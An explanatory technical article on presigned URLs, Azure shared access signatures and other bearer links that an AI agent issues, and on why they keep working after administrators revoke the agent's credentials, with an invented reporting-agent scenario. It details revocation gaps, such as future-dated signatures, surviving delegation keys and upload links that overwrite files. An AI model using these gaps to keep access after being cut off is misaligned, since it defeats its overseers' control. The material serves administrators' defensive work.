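# Presigned URLs, share links and other bearer capabilities issued by an AI agent

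## What is a bearer capability, and why can it outlast the agent that issued it?

A bearer capability is a link, token or secret that grants specific access to whoever presents it, without checking who they are. The "anyone with the link" option on a shared document creates one, and so does a website that emails a password reset link. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, now create bearer capabilities during ordinary work, for instance when they save a report to cloud storage and paste a download link into a chat. The agent creates these links using its own credentials, which an administrator will revoke when they no longer trust or need the agent. Some links then stop working at once, but others work until a preset expiry time or until somebody deletes them.

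Bearer capabilities are older than AI agents and have several names. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as a token that everyone who has it can use in the same ways. *Good Practices for Capability URLs* (Tennison), a finding of the web standards body W3C, uses "capability URL" for a web address that works the same way. *OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, 2013) calls the opposite a proof token, which works only for a client that can also prove, at each use, that it is the authorised user. Below, the issuer is the agent (or the account it acts through) that created the capability, and a holder is anyone who has a copy, intended or not.

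People accept the looseness because it is convenient: the recipient needs no account and can forward the link to a colleague the sender has never heard of. But everyone usually has the same URL, so, as Tennison notes, revoking it cuts off every holder, whereas an account system can remove one person.

### How an agent gets access and passes it on

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the identity standards group OpenID Foundation, argues that an agent is one more client application to a storage or document service. The agent therefore gets its credentials the way other programs do.

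The simplest arrangement is an access key. Somebody creates an account for the agent at a cloud provider, and the provider returns an identifier, which is sent openly with each request, and a secret, which the agent's software uses to sign the requests. The pair works until somebody disables or deletes it. A temporary session works in much the same way but expires. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a program asks to take on a role, which is a named set of permissions, and AWS returns an access key identifier, a secret key and a session token. AWS's temporary credentials can last from a few minutes to several hours.

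OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask a user to let an app access their files. After the user approves, the agent's software receives an authorization grant, exchanges it at an authorization server for an access token, and presents that token to the service that has the files. Access tokens typically last minutes or hours. A refresh token lasts longer and lets the software get new access tokens, so an agent can continue a long task after its first access token expires.

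Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification makes authorization optional. For servers that support it, the specification recommends OAuth 2.1 if they are reached over the web, and credentials from the environment (the settings the operating system passes to a program) if they run on the agent's own machine. In practice, long-lived keys are much more common than OAuth. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth.

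An agent can use any credential it has to create a separate object that others can use without having that credential. A presigned URL, for example, is a web address with a signature that authorises one storage operation until a stated time. On Amazon's storage service, S3, the agent's software specifies a storage bucket, a file, an operation such as downloading, and an expiry interval, then signs these details with the agent's secret. The recipient can then fetch the file repeatedly in an ordinary browser, without an AWS account. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes such URLs as essentially bearer tokens. For a document share link, the agent instead asks the document service to create the link, and the service stores an entry and returns an address.

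The recipient never sees the agent's credentials in either case. Whether revoking those credentials also disables the link depends on what the service checks when a holder presents the link.

### Signed and recorded capabilities

A service needs a way to tell a genuine link from an invented one, and Lodderstedt describes two for OAuth tokens. A "handle" refers to data stored on the server, which the server looks up to learn what the handle allows. An "assertion" contains its own terms and a signature, so a server can check it without looking anything up, but it is harder to revoke than a handle.

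The same division applies to links. Share links, invites and webhooks are recorded capabilities, which work because the service stores an entry for each one. The address contains a long random string. Tennison recommends at least 120 bits of randomness, which gives about 10^36 possibilities, too many to guess. Deleting the entry ends the capability, but if nobody deletes it or sets an expiry, nothing in the design makes the capability stop working.

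A signed capability has its terms written in the link and a signature that proves them, so the service doesn't need to keep a record of it. Because the agent's software can compute the signature on its own machine, the service often has no trace of the link until somebody uses it.

One is a keyed hash, usually HMAC (hash-based message authentication code). An ordinary hash function H turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Anybody can compute an ordinary hash, though, so it proves nothing about who wrote the text. HMAC mixes in a secret key:

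tag = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ message))

The symbol ‖ means "followed by", and K₁ and K₂ are two variants of the same secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right tag. Suppose the message is "read this file, until 10:00". The agent's software computes the tag and puts both message and tag into the link. When a holder opens the link, the service recomputes the tag from the message with its own copy of the key and compares it with the tag in the link. If the holder has changed 10:00 to 18:00, the tags don't match and the service refuses the request.

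HMAC requires both sides to have the same secret. A public-key signature instead uses a private key to make the signature and a matching public key to check it. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible, so the public key need not be secret, and the service can check links without being able to forge them.

Revocation works almost the same way whether a link was signed with a shared secret or a private key. Nobody can withdraw a single signature, because it stays mathematically valid forever. An administrator can make the service stop accepting the signing key, but this disables every link signed with that key, including those still needed. Disabling the agent may well disable links it signed with its own key, but a key that belongs to a storage account or another service identity can remain valid after the agent is gone.

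The division is not perfectly clean. A service can have a signed link refer to a stored entry, and then check both.

### What decides whether a capability survives

Five questions are usually enough to determine whether a capability still works. It ends as soon as any applicable condition fails, so one unfavourable answer means it has ended.

1. Has the capability expired? Expiry is the end of validity at a time fixed in advance, and it needs no action from anybody. It is the one limit that still works when the administrator does not know the link exists. Many recorded capabilities have no expiry unless the issuer sets one.

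2. Does the service still accept the signing key? This applies to signed capabilities only. On S3 the key is the agent's own credential, and a presigned URL generally ends with that credential even if the URL gives a later time. Other arrangements separate the two.

3. Does the service check the issuer's present permissions at each use? Some services treat a signed request as though the issuer were making it now, so removing the agent's right to read a file also stops the link to that file. Others settle the matter when the agent creates the capability and do not return to it. The link looks the same to its holder either way.

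4. Is there a stored record, and does it depend on the issuer's account? A share link may belong to the person who made it, or to the document, or to the whole workspace. Deleting the agent's account removes the link only if the service ties the one to the other.

5. Does the resource still exist? A link to a deleted file opens nothing, however good its signature. AWS's *Document Generation MCP with AgentCore Runtime*, a sample project, has an agent write Word files and spreadsheets to S3 and return a download link in the chat. The storage deletes each file after seven days, which puts a ceiling on the link whatever has happened to the agent. Deleting the file by hand is a crude remedy, since it also takes the file away from people who should have it.

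None of this recalls a copy that a holder has already downloaded.

### Why agents make this matter more

People have shared links carelessly for decades, and agents add to the problem partly by increasing the volume. Issuing access is now an ordinary tool call, one step among many in a task that nobody may be watching closely. *Available tools*, from the file-storage company Box, lists tools that let an agent issue single-use download and upload URLs, create open shared links, and invite collaborators from outside the organisation. Box keeps all of these off until an administrator turns them on, which suggests that it sees the risk. Microsoft's *Work IQ SharePoint reference (preview)* describes a tool that invites people by email to read or edit a file, and another that does the same for a list. An invitation to a named person is not strictly a bearer capability if the service makes that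 person sign in, but it is a stored grant and can outlast the agent in the same way.

A signed link can also outlast the agent because of where copies of it end up. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ContractBench*, describe presigned URLs, session tokens and HMAC-protected webhooks as routine in business workflows, and they built 33 test tasks around such objects. An agent has to relay a signed URL byte for byte, because truncating it, re-encoding a character or reordering its parameters breaks the signature. The agent therefore leaves a complete working copy wherever it writes the link on its way to the recipient.

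Agent transcripts can contain many secrets. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one developer's agent logs and found credential-like strings in 1,326 records across 16 of 45 sessions. Of those records, 44 were prompts from the human, 654 were messages from the agent, and 628 were arguments the agent passed to tools. This is a small sample, and it counts credentials rather than share links, but links enter the log the same way. A secret can also enter the transcript without the agent repeating it. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a debugging command that listed running processes and exposed an API key in the command line of one of them, which put the key in the transcript.

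Outside the transcript, URLs leak because most software does not treat them as secret. Web servers log them, browsers keep them in their history, and a page can pass its own address to other sites through the Referer header. Jones and Hardt advise against putting tokens in URLs partly for this reason. Some email and endpoint scanners add to the leaks by submitting the links they inspect to outside services. Some of those services publish the links in searchable archives, where people can find them without having to guess the address. Pulse Security's *Sensitive data in URLs* (2026) found private Dropbox and Google Photos links on one such site, urlscan.io, including links to medical documents. A query to another, AlienVault OTX, pointed to a list of 24,179 entries for OneDrive's short-link domain.

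Links are only part of what an agent leaves behind. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a protocol for certifying that a retired agent's authority can no longer take effect. The carriers of authority it lists are tasks, child processes, delegated credentials, sessions, queue records, timers, scheduled jobs, webhooks, reservations, retry records and operations at a provider. Revoking the token that started the work disables one of these carriers and can leave the others active.

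### The reporting agent

One invented case makes the differences between services easier to follow. A company runs an agent that prepares a weekly sales report. It starts work at 09:00, and by 09:30 it has issued six things:

- an S3 presigned URL, so that a client can download the finished report;
- an Azure shared access signature (SAS), Azure Storage's form of signed URL, so that an outside auditor can read the spreadsheets behind it;
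- a Google Cloud signed URL, so that a supplier can upload its delivery figures;
- a document share link, so that the sales team can read the draft;
- a chat invite, so that a freelance designer can join the workspace where the team discusses the report;
- a webhook, an arrangement by which one service sends an HTTP request to another address when an event occurs, so that a dashboard gets a notice whenever somebody changes the source data.

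At 09:30 an administrator cuts the agent off. This could mean disabling an access key, ending a temporary session, revoking an OAuth token, removing a permission or deleting the account. A service can respond differently to each of these, though the administrator may think of them as one decision.

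## What happens to an S3 presigned URL when the agent's AWS credentials are revoked?

Revoking the AWS credential that the reporting agent used to sign the client's download link also disables the link, which makes S3 one of the easier services to clean up after. But an administrator in a hurry often switches off something else, such as the server the agent runs on or the user account behind its session, and the link keeps working.

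### How the agent's software signs the URL

Suppose the agent saves its report as weekly.pdf and signs a download link at 09:20 UTC on 30 November 2026, to last seven days. Its software follows Signature Version 4, AWS's published method for signing requests. An ordinary signed request must in most cases reach AWS within five minutes of its timestamp. A presigned URL has one extra parameter that widens this window. AWS's *Authenticating Requests* lists the parameters that follow the file name:

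| Parameter | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| X-Amz-Algorithm | AWS4-HMAC-SHA256 | Names the signing method |
| X-Amz-Credential | key identifier/20261130/eu-west-1/s3/aws4_request | Identifies the access key, and the day, region and service the signature is for |
| X-Amz-Date | 20261130T092000Z | Start of the validity period |
| X-Amz-Expires | 604800 | Length of the period in seconds, from 1 to 604,800 (seven days) |
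| X-Amz-SignedHeaders | host | Lists the request headers the signature covers |
| X-Amz-Security-Token | a long string | Session token, present only if the credential is temporary |
| X-Amz-Signature | 64 hexadecimal digits | The signature itself |

The software first writes the request in a fixed layout, called the canonical request, so that the signer and S3 hash the same text. The canonical request consists of the method (GET for a download), the file's path, every parameter in the table except the signature, the signed headers with their values, the names of those headers, and the constant UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD. Other AWS requests have a hash of the transmitted data there instead, but the signer of an upload link can't supply one because the holder hasn't yet chosen what to upload.

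The text that the software actually signs is shorter, and has four lines:

```
AWS4-HMAC-SHA256
20261130T092000Z
20261130/eu-west-1/s3/aws4_request
<SHA-256 hash of the canonical request>
```

It doesn't sign this with the agent's secret key directly. It derives a narrower key first, using HMAC four times, with each result serving as the key for the next step:

```
k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + secret key, "20261130")
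k2 = HMAC(k1, "eu-west-1")
k3 = HMAC(k2, "s3")
k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(k4, the four lines above)
```

The key k4 is valid for one date, one region and one service, so someone who stole it could not use it to sign requests to other AWS services.

None of these steps requires a call to AWS. AWS publishes a worked example, with a dummy secret and the expected signature, that a developer can reproduce offline. AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) explains that administrators therefore can't limit the creation of presigned URLs, only whether they work. An agent can create a correctly formed link to a file it has no right to read, and the request will fail only when somebody opens the link.

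The signer also chooses the date from which the seven-day maximum runs. AWS notes that the signing method doesn't prevent a program from writing a future time into X-Amz-Date and holding the URL until then. If the agent used a permanent key, its links could therefore still work more than a week after its last run, but deactivating the key disables them.

### What S3 checks when somebody opens the link

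When a client opens the link, S3 uses the access key ID to identify who signed it, then checks that the signature is valid and the URL has not expired. If the credential is temporary, its session must also still be active.

S3 then checks whether the signer currently has permission to make the request. AWS manages users, roles and permissions in Identity and Access Management (IAM), and it writes permissions as policies, which are lists of statements that allow or deny actions. A policy can belong to the role or user, to one session, to the storage bucket or to the whole organisation, and a presigned request has to satisfy all those that apply. AWS states that the result depends on the signer's permissions when the URL is used, not when it was signed. If the agent could read weekly.pdf at 09:20 but can't at 09:35, the client can't use the URL to read it at 09:35 either.

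S3 applies network conditions to the link's holder rather than to the agent that signed it. If the agent signs a link inside the company's data centre and the client opens it at home, S3 checks the client's home IP address. A policy that allows requests only from the company network would block the client but not the agent's own downloads.

Together these checks give a simple rule:

URL ends = earliest of (signing date + stated interval, end of session, revocation of credential, loss of permission)

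A permanent key has no session to end. The first two times are fixed when the agent signs the URL, while the last two require someone to act. Loss of permission is also reversible, because S3 checks only current permissions. If an administrator blocks the agent's role for an hour and then lifts the block, any link that hasn't expired will work again.

### How long a URL can last

| What signed the URL | Longest life of the URL |
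|---|---|
| Access key of an IAM user | 7 days |
| Assumed role | What remains of the session: 1 hour by default, 12 hours at most |
| Temporary session that a user requests directly | What remains of the session: 12 hours by default, 36 hours at most |
| Role on an EC2 instance (a rented virtual server) | What remains of the credentials, which last about 6 hours |
| Role in an ECS container | What remains of the credentials, which typically rotate every 1 to 6 hours |
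| S3's web console | Between 1 minute and 12 hours, as the user chooses |

An administrator can set a maximum session length for a role, but the limit doesn't apply to every session. According to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, it does not apply to the credentials an EC2 instance receives. AWS gives a similar warning about services that assume a role for themselves, such as Lambda. An administrator who sets the maximum to one hour and runs the agent on EC2 should therefore plan for six-hour sessions.

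The limits on temporary credentials all count from the start of the session, so a link that the agent signs five hours into a six-hour session lasts one hour at most. The agent's software doesn't detect this and sets the URL's expiry to 604800 seconds (one week) as instructed. Signing doesn't involve a request to S3, so S3 can't reject the value, and the agent mistakenly tells the client that the link works for a week. The mismatch is common enough that AWS covers it in its FAQ.

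### Cutting off a one-hour session at 09:30

Suppose the reporting agent assumed a role for one hour at 09:00 on 30 November and signed the client's link at 09:20 for seven days. The link states an expiry of 09:20 on 7 December, but it stops working when the session ends at 10:00 on 30 November. If nobody intervenes, the link works for 40 minutes. At 09:30 it has 30 minutes left, and the administrator's next action determines whether the client, or anyone else with a copy, can use it during that time.

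Stopping the agent's process or shutting down its server does not affect the link. S3 never contacts the process after it has created the URL.

**Deleting the user who assumed the role** doesn't help, because the session belongs to the role and continues until 10:00. Deactivating the access key the user had used to assume the role fails for the same reason.

**Denying sessions issued before 09:30** stops the link from working. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that nobody can revoke temporary credentials once AWS has issued them. Other AWS pages use "revoke" to mean that an administrator removes all of the session's permissions, though the session remains formally valid. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a console button that does this by attaching a policy named AWSRevokeOlderSessions to the role. The policy denies every action if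 aws:TokenIssueTime, the time at which AWS created the session's credentials, is earlier than a cutoff.

The cutoff applies to when the session began, not when the link was signed. A cutoff of 09:10 would stop the link signed at 09:20, because the session began at 09:00. But if the agent's software assumes the role again at 09:35, it gets a new session that the policy doesn't cover and can sign a new link. The administrator therefore also has to stop the agent from assuming the role, preferably before setting the cutoff.

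**Removing the role's permission** to read the file also disables the link, and the change applies to sessions that AWS issued before it as well as later ones. However, if the bucket's own policy grants the role access, the link keeps working. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* advises adding an explicit deny in that case, because a deny overrides any allow.

**A deny in the bucket policy** also disables the link, but links the agent signed for files in other buckets still work. The statement must cover the objects in the bucket (the bucket's name followed by /*), because downloading is an operation on an object. AWS's sample policy for this purpose names only the bucket, so an administrator who copied it unchanged would leave the download link working.

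The administrator can narrow the deny to one role and one file, which is about as close as S3 comes to cancelling a single link. This still blocks the role's own access to that file and every other link the role issued for it.

### The same link signed with a permanent key

Now suppose that somebody gave the agent an IAM user with a permanent access key, and the agent signed the link with that. There is no session to cut it short, so the link really does last until 09:20 on 7 December. The same actions at 09:30 give rather different results:

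| Action at 09:30 | Link signed in the role session | Link signed with the user's key |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the process or server | Works until 10:00 | Works for the full 7 days |
| Delete the user | Works until 10:00 | Stops |
| Deactivate the user's access key | Works until 10:00 | Stops |
| Deny sessions issued before 09:30 | Stops | Works for the full 7 days |
| Explicitly deny the role or user access to the file | Stops | Stops |
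| Deny the role or user in the bucket policy | Stops | Stops |

Revoking sessions does not block requests signed with a permanent access key. AWS explains that these requests have no token issue time, so the deny statement that revocation adds never applies to them. An administrator who tries to use "Revoke active sessions" may find that it has no effect, or that there is no role to use it on.

Permanent keys deserve their poor reputation, partly because a forgotten link signed with one can keep working for up to a week. They are easier to revoke cleanly, though. Deactivating the key ends every link it signed and affects only the programs that use that key. Links signed with a one-hour session automatically expire within the hour, but ending the session early takes more knowledge and is more likely to disrupt other work. For an agent that issues links nobody tracks, automatic expiry seems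 more valuable than easy revocation.

### What WithSecure's tests found

In *Pre-signed at your service* (WithSecure, 2023), de Jager tested several of these cases. In the first, he signed a download link on an EC2 instance, using the instance's role, and then terminated the instance. The link kept working for 6 to 6.5 hours. In the second, an IAM user assumed a role and signed a link, and de Jager then deleted the user. That link worked for another hour. In the third, a user with direct access to the bucket signed the link with its own key, and the link stopped working once he deleted the user.

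All three results fit AWS's current documentation. The first is half an hour longer than the six-hour lifetime AWS gives for EC2 credentials, but AWS describes that figure as approximate. The second matches the default one-hour role session, and the third matches the rule that a URL stops working when the credential that signed it becomes invalid. The article's 36-hour limit for IAM users is out of date. It gives seven days only for IAM users with Signature Version 4, while AWS now lists seven days as the only limit for IAM users. AWS still gives 36 hours as the maximum for sessions that users request directly.

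These are a few trials by one person, and they cover only downloads. De Jager recommends revoking the role's sessions but doesn't report how quickly that stops a link. The closest thing to a test is a post on AWS's user forum, *Temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant*. The poster had obtained one-hour credentials through S3 Access Grants, which gives temporary access to part of a bucket. Halfway through the hour, the poster deleted the grant and added a session revocation policy to the role that had requested access, but access continued until the hour was up.

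The replies suggest slow propagation or a badly chosen cutoff time. A more likely explanation is that the policy was attached to the wrong role. Access Grants obtains the credentials by assuming a role that an administrator registered for the storage location, so revoking the requesting role's sessions wouldn't affect those credentials. Nobody in the thread tested either idea. The case suggests checking which identity signed a link before deciding what to revoke, and the link's X-Amz-Credential parameter is a good place to start.

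### The cost of revoking a shared role

The revocation button denies all actions to everyone whose session on the role predates the cutoff, and AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work. If the reporting agent shares a role with the billing system, using the button to cancel one download link also interrupts billing. De Jager found no easy way to list a role's active sessions and pick out the bad one.

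An ordinary program can recover from a revocation by assuming the role again. Recovery is harder on EC2, where programs get the role's credentials from the metadata service, a local address on each instance. In *Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things*, Mogull (2023) revoked the role's sessions while running a small test application that read from S3. The application kept failing because the metadata service continued to supply the revoked credentials until their normal expiry.

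Giving the instance a new role and blocking the old one did not help either. The application had the old credentials in memory, and the Python library it used checks for new ones only 15 minutes before the old ones expire. By default, a legitimate program can stop working for up to about six hours. The security company Uptycs found that stopping and starting the instance gets fresh credentials, but rebooting it does not. Attaching a new instance profile, the container that EC2 uses to link a role to a server, also works. Removing the role from the existing profile is a poor substitute because AWS says this can take up to an hour to take effect.

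The administrator can limit the damage by editing the cutoff. If the agent's session began at 09:00 and the billing system's at 09:10, a cutoff of 09:05 stops the agent's session without affecting the billing system's, though it also stops any older session. AWS also lets a policy deny one session by name, if whoever set up the agent gave its sessions a recognisable name. A session name can change when one role assumes another, but a separate label, the source identity, can't change once set and carries over into later sessions.

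Mogull preferred to route the application's S3 traffic through a private connection, then deny the role any request from outside the company's private network on AWS. The application kept working, and stolen credentials were useless outside that network. The same policy would disable presigned links for outside holders, including useful links as well as suspicious ones, because S3 applies the network condition to them.

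Nobody can revoke the sessions of a service-linked role, which AWS creates for one of its own services. For roles that come from IAM Identity Center, AWS's central sign-in product, the administrator has to revoke the session in Identity Center itself.

### How quickly a change takes effect

"Stops" in the table above means "stops within minutes." Administrators' changes go to a single IAM control plane in Virginia, which serves all commercial regions. AWS then sends the changes to each region, where a read-only copy checks requests. A link to a bucket in Ireland can therefore work for a short while after an administrator saves a deny policy. AWS says policy updates may take a few minutes. The revocation button sets its cutoff about 30 seconds in the future to allow for some of this delay, so that it also covers a session the agent renews just as the administrator clicks.

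An outage can make the delay much longer. If a region loses contact with the control plane, administrators may be unable to change permissions, while permanent keys keep working there indefinitely. This design sensibly keeps customers' systems running, but it means revocation can fail when other things are also going wrong. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* recommends checking that a change has propagated before relying on it. An administrator can easily check a presigned URL by opening it again.

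### Uploads and unfinished downloads

An agent can also sign an upload link, and the same earliest-of rule determines when it stops working. Until then, the holder can upload repeatedly, and each upload replaces any existing file with that name. The signature usually doesn't restrict what the holder uploads, because it covers the constant UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD instead of the file's contents. Somebody with an old upload link to weekly.pdf that still works could therefore replace the finished report with another document, which the client would then receive through a valid download link.

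Deleting the file disables a download link but not an upload link, because the next upload recreates the file. De Jager raises the more serious possibility that someone holding an upload link to an archive of program code could overwrite the archive with malicious code. He did not test this, but the signing method doesn't prevent it if the signer had permission to write there.

S3 checks a presigned URL's expiry when the request arrives, so a client that starts a large download at 09:59 can finish it after the link expires at 10:00. If the connection drops and the client's software makes a new request after expiry, S3 refuses it. AWS describes this behavior only for expiry, but S3 checks credentials and permissions at the same moment, so a download already running when access is revoked at 09:30 can very probably finish too.

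### Links that another service signs

Everything so far applies to URLs signed with the agent's own credentials. AWS services also sign URLs for their customers, and some use the service's credentials. For example, Lambda's GetFunction operation returns information about a function, including a presigned URL for downloading its code from a bucket that the Lambda team controls.

Lambda itself signs the URL that GetFunction returns. AWS points out that restrictions on the caller, such as a rule that requests must come from a certain network address, therefore don't apply to the URL. The customer's policies don't apply either, because the bucket isn't the customer's. If the agent calls GetFunction at 09:29, revoking its credentials at 09:30 prevents further calls but leaves the URL working until it expires. It expires after 10 minutes, which AWS describes as current behaviour and doesn't promise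 to keep. Function code sometimes contains passwords and keys, and one download in that time is enough to expose them.

The signer varies across AWS services. Amazon's container registry, ECR, has an operation that returns a URL for part of a software image, valid for one hour and again signed by AWS. S3 Object Lambda, which transforms files as programs fetch them, signs a 61-second URL with the original caller's identity, so that caller's permissions apply. The download button in the S3 console also signs with the user's own credentials, and its URL lasts five minutes.

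A company can create the same separation by accident. If the reporting agent reaches S3 through an MCP server, the agent may have only an OAuth token for that server, while the server signs links with its own role. Revoking the token at 09:30 stops the agent from requesting more links. The client's existing link keeps working until the server's session expires, unless the administrator acts against the server's role, which other agents may be using.

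## What happens to an Azure shared access signature?

An S3 presigned URL usually depends on the credential the agent works with. In Azure Storage, Microsoft's counterpart to S3, an agent signs in with one credential and signs links with a different key, so the links can keep working after an administrator revokes the sign-in. What ends a shared access signature (SAS) depends mostly on whose key signed it.

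### Three kinds of SAS

Azure keeps data in storage accounts, which can hold containers of files (called blobs), file shares, message queues and tables. Each account has two keys, and Microsoft's *Manage storage account access keys* warns that they give full access to the account's data and can be used to create shared access signature (SAS) links. A program can avoid using these keys by signing in through Microsoft Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Administrators then control what the program can do through role assignments, which give an identity a set of permissions over certain resources.

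| Kind | Key that signs it | What it can cover | Longest life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | Account key | Several storage services in one account | No limit by default |
| Service SAS | Account key | Resources in one storage service | No limit by default |
| User delegation SAS | User delegation key, which an Entra identity requests | Part of what that identity can access | 7 days |

Microsoft added the user delegation SAS in 2019. Microsoft's *Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage blobs* explains that before then, a program that issued links needed the account key, which gave it full control of the account even if it only had to read a few files.

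An agent that uses the account key is also harder to cut off. It needs either the key or permission to fetch it. Once it has a copy, disabling its Entra identity doesn't invalidate the key, because the key works without Entra. Any software that still has the copy can keep reading the data and signing new links until somebody rotates (replaces) the key.

### From OAuth token to working link

Suppose the reporting agent issues a user delegation SAS so that the auditor can read the spreadsheets in a container named sales-data. The procedure in Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* would go as follows:

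1. An administrator gives the agent's Entra identity permission to read the container and permission to request user delegation keys.
2. At 09:00 on 30 November the agent's software gets an OAuth access token from Entra ID.
3. At 09:05 it presents the token to Azure Storage and requests a user delegation key for seven days, the maximum. Azure Storage returns a secret key, along with the key's start and end times and the identifiers of the agent and its organisation.
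4. At 09:20 the software writes the terms of the link in a fixed order and computes an HMAC over them with the delegation key. This step needs no contact with Azure.
5. The auditor opens the link, and Azure Storage checks it.

These are the link's main parameters:

```
sp=rl                      read files and list them
st=2026-11-30T09:20:00Z    start of the link's validity
se=2026-12-07T09:00:00Z    end of the link's validity
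sr=c                       the link covers a whole container
skoid=<object ID>          the identity that requested the key
skt=2026-11-30T09:05:00Z   start of the delegation key
ske=2026-12-07T09:05:00Z   end of the delegation key
sig=<signature>            the HMAC
```

The delegation key is independent of the OAuth token that the software used to get it. The token may expire around 10:00, but the key and the auditor's link remain valid until 7 December. Revoking the token at 09:30 does not invalidate either of them.

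A surviving delegation key is a bigger problem than one surviving link because its holder can sign any number of links with it. If the administrator revokes only the token at 09:30, the agent's software can still sign a link at 15:00 to any file the agent's roles allow it to read. People may not know the key exists because, according to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS for a container or blob*, Azure's command-line tool creates one automatically when it makes a SAS.

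Azure Storage does check more than the signature when somebody uses the link. Naveen_Baliga (2022), in *Troubleshooting the 403 error for User Delegation SAS in Azure Storage*, lists the checks for Microsoft's support blog. The link's validity period must fall within the key's, and the request must arrive within the link's period. The signature must match the resource. The permissions in the link must allow the operation, and so must the current roles of the identity that requested the key. The holder's access is therefore:

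access = permissions in the link ∩ current permissions of the identity

The symbol ∩ means "whatever both include". The auditor can't write to sales-data, even if the agent can, because the link has only read and list permission. If the agent loses permission to read, the auditor loses it too.

### Ending a user delegation SAS early

Microsoft's reference gives two ways to do this, and they have rather different side effects.

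**Changing or removing role assignments** affects every link that depends on a permission the agent's identity loses, and interrupts any other program that uses the same identity. The administrator has to check for roles at every level, because a role over the whole subscription (the billing unit that contains the storage account) can still give the agent access after its role on the container is removed. Removing only the permission to request delegation keys stops the agent from getting another key but should not affect existing links, because Azure checks for permission to the data when someone uses a link.

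This method can be undone, sometimes by accident. *Delete and ReSAStore*, Sivakumaran's study for the security company WithSecure, warns that reassigning the roles makes the links work again. If the administrator repairs the agent and restores its roles on 3 December, the auditor's old link will work again until 7 December.

**Revoking the user delegation keys** permanently invalidates the links, and Microsoft calls it the quickest method, but it affects the whole storage account. Microsoft's sample code identifies only a resource group and a storage account, so it can't single out one agent's key. Cloud Guru's training exercise *Create a User Delegation SAS using Azure CLI* describes the matching command as revoking all the account's delegation keys. Other agents and employees therefore also lose their user delegation links to that account, and must request new keys and send out new links.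 The reporting agent can request a new key too if it still has its roles and can sign in, so the administrator should deal with its roles and sign-in access first.

Neither method is necessarily instant, because Azure Storage caches both delegation keys and role assignments. Microsoft warns of a delay but doesn't say how long it lasts. A Microsoft moderator on Microsoft Q&A wrote in 2024 that role changes can take up to 10 minutes. If the link still works a minute after an administrator removes a role, the administrator may just need to wait.

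### Does disabling the agent's identity help?

Many administrators would start by disabling or deleting the agent's Entra identity, but the effect on an existing user delegation SAS appears to be undocumented. Microsoft's training page *Manage access with stored access policies* tells readers to revoke the Entra credentials used to create the delegation key. Microsoft's technical reference gives only the two methods above. Neither covers disabling or deleting the identity, and Naveen_Baliga's list doesn't include a check that the identity is still enabled.

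The technical reference seems safer to rely on because it is more specific and agrees with that list. "Credentials" could also mean the agent's password or client secret. Changing either would stop the agent from getting new tokens, but the delegation key doesn't depend on the token. If Azure checks only role assignments, the auditor's link would keep working after the identity is disabled, as long as the identity keeps its roles. Deleting the identity might or might not end the link. An administrator should still disable the identity to stop the agent from signing in, but should not assume that this revokes the link.

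### Ending a SAS signed with the account key

Account SAS and service SAS links don't depend on the agent's Entra identity, so removing its roles or revoking delegation keys doesn't affect them.

A service SAS can be fairly easy to cancel if the issuer tied it to a stored access policy. This policy is an entry on a container, file share, queue or table that can hold a start time, an expiry time and permissions. The link refers to the policy by name, and Azure looks up the terms at each use, so the link depends on a stored record as well as its signature. Deleting the policy disables every link that refers to it, including other people's, but programs that use the account key keep working. Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy* says that deletion takes effect immediately, while a new or edited policy can take up to 30 seconds.

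Each container can have only five stored access policies, so an agent that sends links to a hundred recipients can't give each recipient a separate policy. The issuer must name the policy when signing the link, because an administrator can't attach one afterwards. Sivakumaran points out that creating a new policy with a deleted policy's name makes the old links usable again.

Without a policy, the usual remedy is to rotate the account key. This disables every account SAS and service SAS signed with the old key, but also breaks any program still using that key. The link doesn't show which of the two account keys was used to sign it, so an administrator who can't find out may have to rotate both. Microsoft's caching warning covers delegation keys and role assignments but doesn't mention account keys.

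An administrator can also turn off all account-key access. According to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*, Azure then refuses all service and account SAS links but still accepts user delegation ones. Programs that authenticate with an account key also stop working, but if every program already signs in through Entra, the setting disables the links with almost no other disruption.

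### A deleted file can bring its old link back

Deleting the data stops a SAS from working only until somebody creates new data with the same name. Sivakumaran deleted and recreated containers and blobs, and found that all three kinds of SAS worked on the replacements. The signature covers the resource's name but nothing unique to that copy. This is quite likely to matter for a weekly reporting agent. If it deletes the sales-data container every Monday and recreates it under the same name, a link meant for one week's figures also opens the next week's, until the link expires.

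When Sivakumaran deleted and recreated the whole storage account, the old links stopped working. Sivakumaran suggested that Azure give each container a unique identifier and include it in the signature. Microsoft's security team decided the issue didn't meet its bar for a fix, but passed the report to other teams.

### The 38-terabyte exposure

People caused the best-known SAS failure, but an agent could easily repeat it. Microsoft's AI researchers maintained a public GitHub repository with image-recognition models and an account SAS link for downloading them. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. That data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.

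The link also gave full control instead of read-only access. Anyone with the link could have replaced the published models with files that ran malicious code on the computers of people who loaded them. The storage account was private, and would have looked private to anyone who inspected its settings.

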